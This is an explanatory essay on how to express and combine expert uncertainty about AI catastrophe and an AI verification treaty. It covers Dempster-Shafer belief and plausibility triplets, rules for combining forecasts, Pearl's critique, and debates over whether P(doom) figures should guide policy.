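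Similarly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A 50% chance is a substantial claim about a treaty that needs Washington and Beijing to accept inspectors. If the ministry distrusts the panel's reasoning, it has better options than moving the estimate towards 50%. It can move the estimate towards the base rate for similar treaties, which may well be below 11%, or correct it by the error shown in a calibration table. If the evidence supports no single number, the ministry can use a method that leaves part of the belief uncommitted instead of dividing that part equally between success and failure.

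## When one probability hides too much ignorance

A confidence grade can show how little an expert knows, but the grade is lost when someone puts her probability into a calculation. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes representing that ignorance in the numbers themselves. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

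He would ask experts for a triplet of numbers, [C, N, I], that sum to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which two statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists medicine, defence and risk analysis among the fields that now use it.

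### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die with three hidden faces. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one face certainly has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two faces are certainly blank and the other four could all have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

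The triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. If there is no ignorance, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

Even with some faces hidden, the true chance of a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. Evidence about AI or treaties rarely sets such firm limits, since most of it comes from people who may be unreliable. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury should have an 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her testimony isn't evidence either way.

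A Bayesian, who would use ordinary probability throughout, would also ask how often an unreliable witness accuses Mustard. Laskey (2013) explains in *Belief in Belief Functions* that the theory does not condition on parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. This omission can change the result greatly. Suppose there are six equally likely suspects, and that when this witness is unreliable she accuses Mustard whatever happened. In 30 such cases, Mustard would be guilty in five, and she would accuse him in all five. He would be innocent in the other 25, and she would accuse him in the five where she is unreliable. Her accusation would make his guilt only 50% likely. Lohn states that the probability is above 80%, which is true only for some kinds of unreliability, such as naming a suspect at random. The same problem arises with an expert who would predict an AI catastrophe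 whatever the evidence showed.

### Subtracting belief from 1

Suppose an expert gives the triplet [0.15, 0.25, 0.60] for the claim that verification will fail. She is 15% certain that it will fail and 25% certain that it will work, and the remaining 60% is ignorance. Her triplet for the claim that it will work is [0.25, 0.15, 0.60].

| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Verification fails | 15% | 75% |
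| Verification works | 25% | 85% |

Subtracting the expert's 15% belief in failure from 100% gives the *plausibility* of success, 85%. It would give the probability of success only if the 15% were an ordinary probability of failure. An official who reads the 85% as the chance that verification will work is treating all of the expert's ignorance as belief in success. Her belief in success is 25%, which is 100% minus the 75% plausibility of failure.

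The ratio of plausibility to belief grows when a forecast depends on several steps. If each of the agreement's four steps had these numbers, and the evidence about each step were independent, the belief that the agreement would succeed would be 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and the plausibility would be 0.85⁴, or 52%.

### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, nothing counts against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 100%. The combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%.

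If they are certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. The analyst multiplies their numbers:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: none (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **First expert: none (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

They agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 0.71 so that they sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief in a catastrophe is similar under both rules, at 4.2% and 3%, but its plausibility is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's.

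Dempster's rule suits sources that cannot really contradict each other, because it treats apparent contradictions as impossible and rules them out, while Yager's rule suits experts whose disagreement suggests that at least one of them is missing something. The choice matters less when the experts admit more ignorance, because they conflict less. If the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, both rules give a belief of about 8% and a plausibility of just under 60%.

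When experts disagree almost completely, Dempster's rule can give absurd results. Suppose one expert gives 99% to an agreement with inspections and 1% to an agreement without them, while another gives 99% to no agreement and 1% to an agreement without inspections. Dempster's rule then gives 100% to an agreement without inspections, because it is the only outcome that neither expert excludes. Yager's rule would instead assign 99.99% to ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes and the variety of rules are an important shortcoming.

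The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because, Lohn explains, each expert supplies independent evidence against a catastrophe. He notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. But, as with extremising, the result depends on the starting point. Bayes' theorem gives 4.2% only if both experts started from 50%, and would give 46% if they had started from 5%. If they had read the same articles, neither calculation would be right, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead. Here it gives 17.4%, the same as the geometric mean of odds. Most specialists on AI risk have read much of the same literature, so logarithmic pooling is probably the best default.

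### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn recovers a probability by leaving out the third number, ignorance, and calculating C/(C + N). Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then give 25%. He points out that a policymaker would want to know which of the two an expert meant, since the first describes a well-understood risk and the second almost total ignorance.

In the second case, however, the 25% depends on only 0.4% of the expert's judgement. If a small discovery raised C from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would jump to 50%. Lohn also describes ignorance as in effect a 50% prior. That would mean dividing the 0.996 equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%, so the two conversions contradict each other.

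*The intersection probability* (2022) compares several proposed conversions. Lohn's formula corresponds to the "relative belief" of an outcome. Dividing ignorance equally among the outcomes is called the "pignistic" transformation, and *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* gives the formula for any number of outcomes. The pignistic result depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If she splits "no catastrophe" into "AI progress stalls" and "safety measures work", catastrophe gets a third of the ignorance instead of half, and its probability falls from 49.9% to 33%.

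### Deciding with belief and plausibility

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, praising it as a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence of *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl warns that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness. He interprets belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which is usually not what a decision-maker needs. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, rather than how likely it is that nothing else could explain the fault.

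He illustrates the danger with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning. Yet Paul's *belief* that he will win is zero, because he doesn't know the filling and so neither heads nor tails guarantees him a win. Learning the filling would raise his belief to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would pay for this useless information. Similarly, a ministry could pay for a study that would raise its belief in the agreement by the same amount whatever the study found.

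*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl, accepts his argument under his assumptions but questions whether they are always necessary. Pearl's objection is also much stronger against using belief functions to make decisions than against using them to report how much evidence an expert has.

The ministry still needs a probability to make decisions. Suppose a backup inspection system costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if verification fails. It is worth buying if the probability of failure is above 10%. If the ministry treats the expert's 15% and 75% as limits on that probability, it should buy the system. If the system cost $40 million, the threshold would be 40%, and the triplet would not determine whether to buy it. The ministry would still have to choose, and Bayesians argue that by choosing, it treats the probability as above or below 40%,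 so it might as well say which.

Many supporters of belief functions agree that people need probabilities to make decisions. Philippe Smets developed the pignistic transformation to produce a probability whenever someone has to make a decision, as *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) describes. Unlike Bayesians, he doesn't think a person's beliefs must take the form of probabilities before then.

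Lohn also admits that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility, because analysts have had more practice at calibrating probabilities. It is also unclear what good calibration would mean here. If an expert gave 200 events a belief of 15% and a plausibility of 75%, and read these as lower and upper limits, either 20% or 70% of the events could happen without proving her wrong. Lohn answers that his main aim is to communicate risk better. That is a fair reason to add his questions to an interview, but the ministry would still have no way to tell which experts answer them well.

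### What the questions could reveal about a 250-fold disagreement

Lohn applies his triplets to a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

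Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have the same belief in a catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. His formula turns these into probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. The groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

The example works only if both groups leave their ignorance out when they state a probability. If they divided it equally, the same triplets would give 25% and 50%, and the 250-fold gap would shrink to a factor of two. A half-ignorant sceptic who divided it this way would not have answered 0.1%. The participants' reasons also suggest a real difference in belief, as Lohn recognises. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the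 sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly.

Researchers could test Lohn's interpretation by asking each group how strong the evidence is on both sides. If the sceptics said the evidence against a catastrophe was strong, researchers could ask what it was and whether it applied to AI. If they said there was hardly any evidence either way, their 0.1% would need another justification, such as a low base rate for events of this kind.

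When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely AI would cause a disaster. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle it, since the answer to one of the best short-term questions the participants found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

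### Whether these probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further, concluding from the same disagreement that governments should not base policy on such numbers at all. When they reposted the essay in 2026, they wrote that newer estimates are no more rigorous.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. The risk of an asteroid causing human extinction has the first two, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction caused by AI has neither. In their view, nobody can infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good track record on other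 kinds of questions does not help either, since nobody would trust a good election forecaster's prediction that aliens were about to land.

They add that scores barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

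That calculation uses the average score over all events, and hardly any of them are rare. A calibration table limited to rare events would be far more sensitive. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 500 independent events that in fact almost never happen, probably none of them will happen. A calibrated forecaster would get that result less than 1% of the time. But the table wouldn't show whether she could judge the probability of extinction, so the objection about similar cases still applies.

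Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or in the essay's claim that restrictions would increase it. The reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

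The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle for ordinary regulation, but a person who thinks the harm would be irreversible may put the burden on developers. No forecasting method can settle which is right. Lohn starts from the same ignorance but expects large plausibility figures to encourage stronger policies. Yet an expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible and safety 99.9% plausible, so a government that hears only one of these figures will think that ignorance supports one side.

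Narayanan and Kapoor do see a useful role in policy for forecasts of AI milestones, whose results people can check within a few years.

### Probability intervals and scenario planning

A ministry that finds one number too precise can use a probability interval instead, treating every probability from, say, 5% to 30% as reasonable. When evidence arrives, it updates each probability in the interval by Bayes' rule. Suppose the United States and China open formal talks, which is four times as likely if the agreement will be in force in 2035 as if it will not. The 5% then rises to 17% and the 30% rises to 63%.

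Each member of this imaginary panel is coherent, so none would pay to learn what was in Mary's sandwich. Intervals can also express some judgements that belief functions cannot. One of Pearl's examples is the judgement that each of three possible outcomes has a probability below 50%.

However, intervals are often too wide to be useful, and evidence can make them wider, as it does here. Complete ignorance is worse, because a ministry that starts with an interval of 0% to 100% keeps it after any evidence short of proof. The members who began at 0% and 100% never move. The ministry also needs a rule for decisions on which the members disagree. It could prepare for the worst probability in the interval, for instance, but then the choice of end points matters as much as the choice of a single number would have.

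Scenario planning relies least on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, rather than seeking the best plan for one predicted future. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also suggest naming in advance the events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help.

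For the agreement, the ministry might consider three futures: talks begin early, a serious accident forces governments to negotiate, or the leading powers race to build more capable AI. Research on how to inspect data centres would help in the first two, and might still be useful in the third if relations later improved. A large team of treaty negotiators would be valuable only if talks began. The ministry could therefore fund the research now and plan how to hire negotiators quickly.

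This approach still requires probability judgements. Someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and a ministry that can't afford to prepare for all of them must decide which deserve the most money. If it spends half its budget on the accident scenario, it is giving that scenario a lot of weight, because of either its likelihood or its consequences. Unless officials record which reason they had, they won't know whether to change the budget when the estimated chance of an accident falls.
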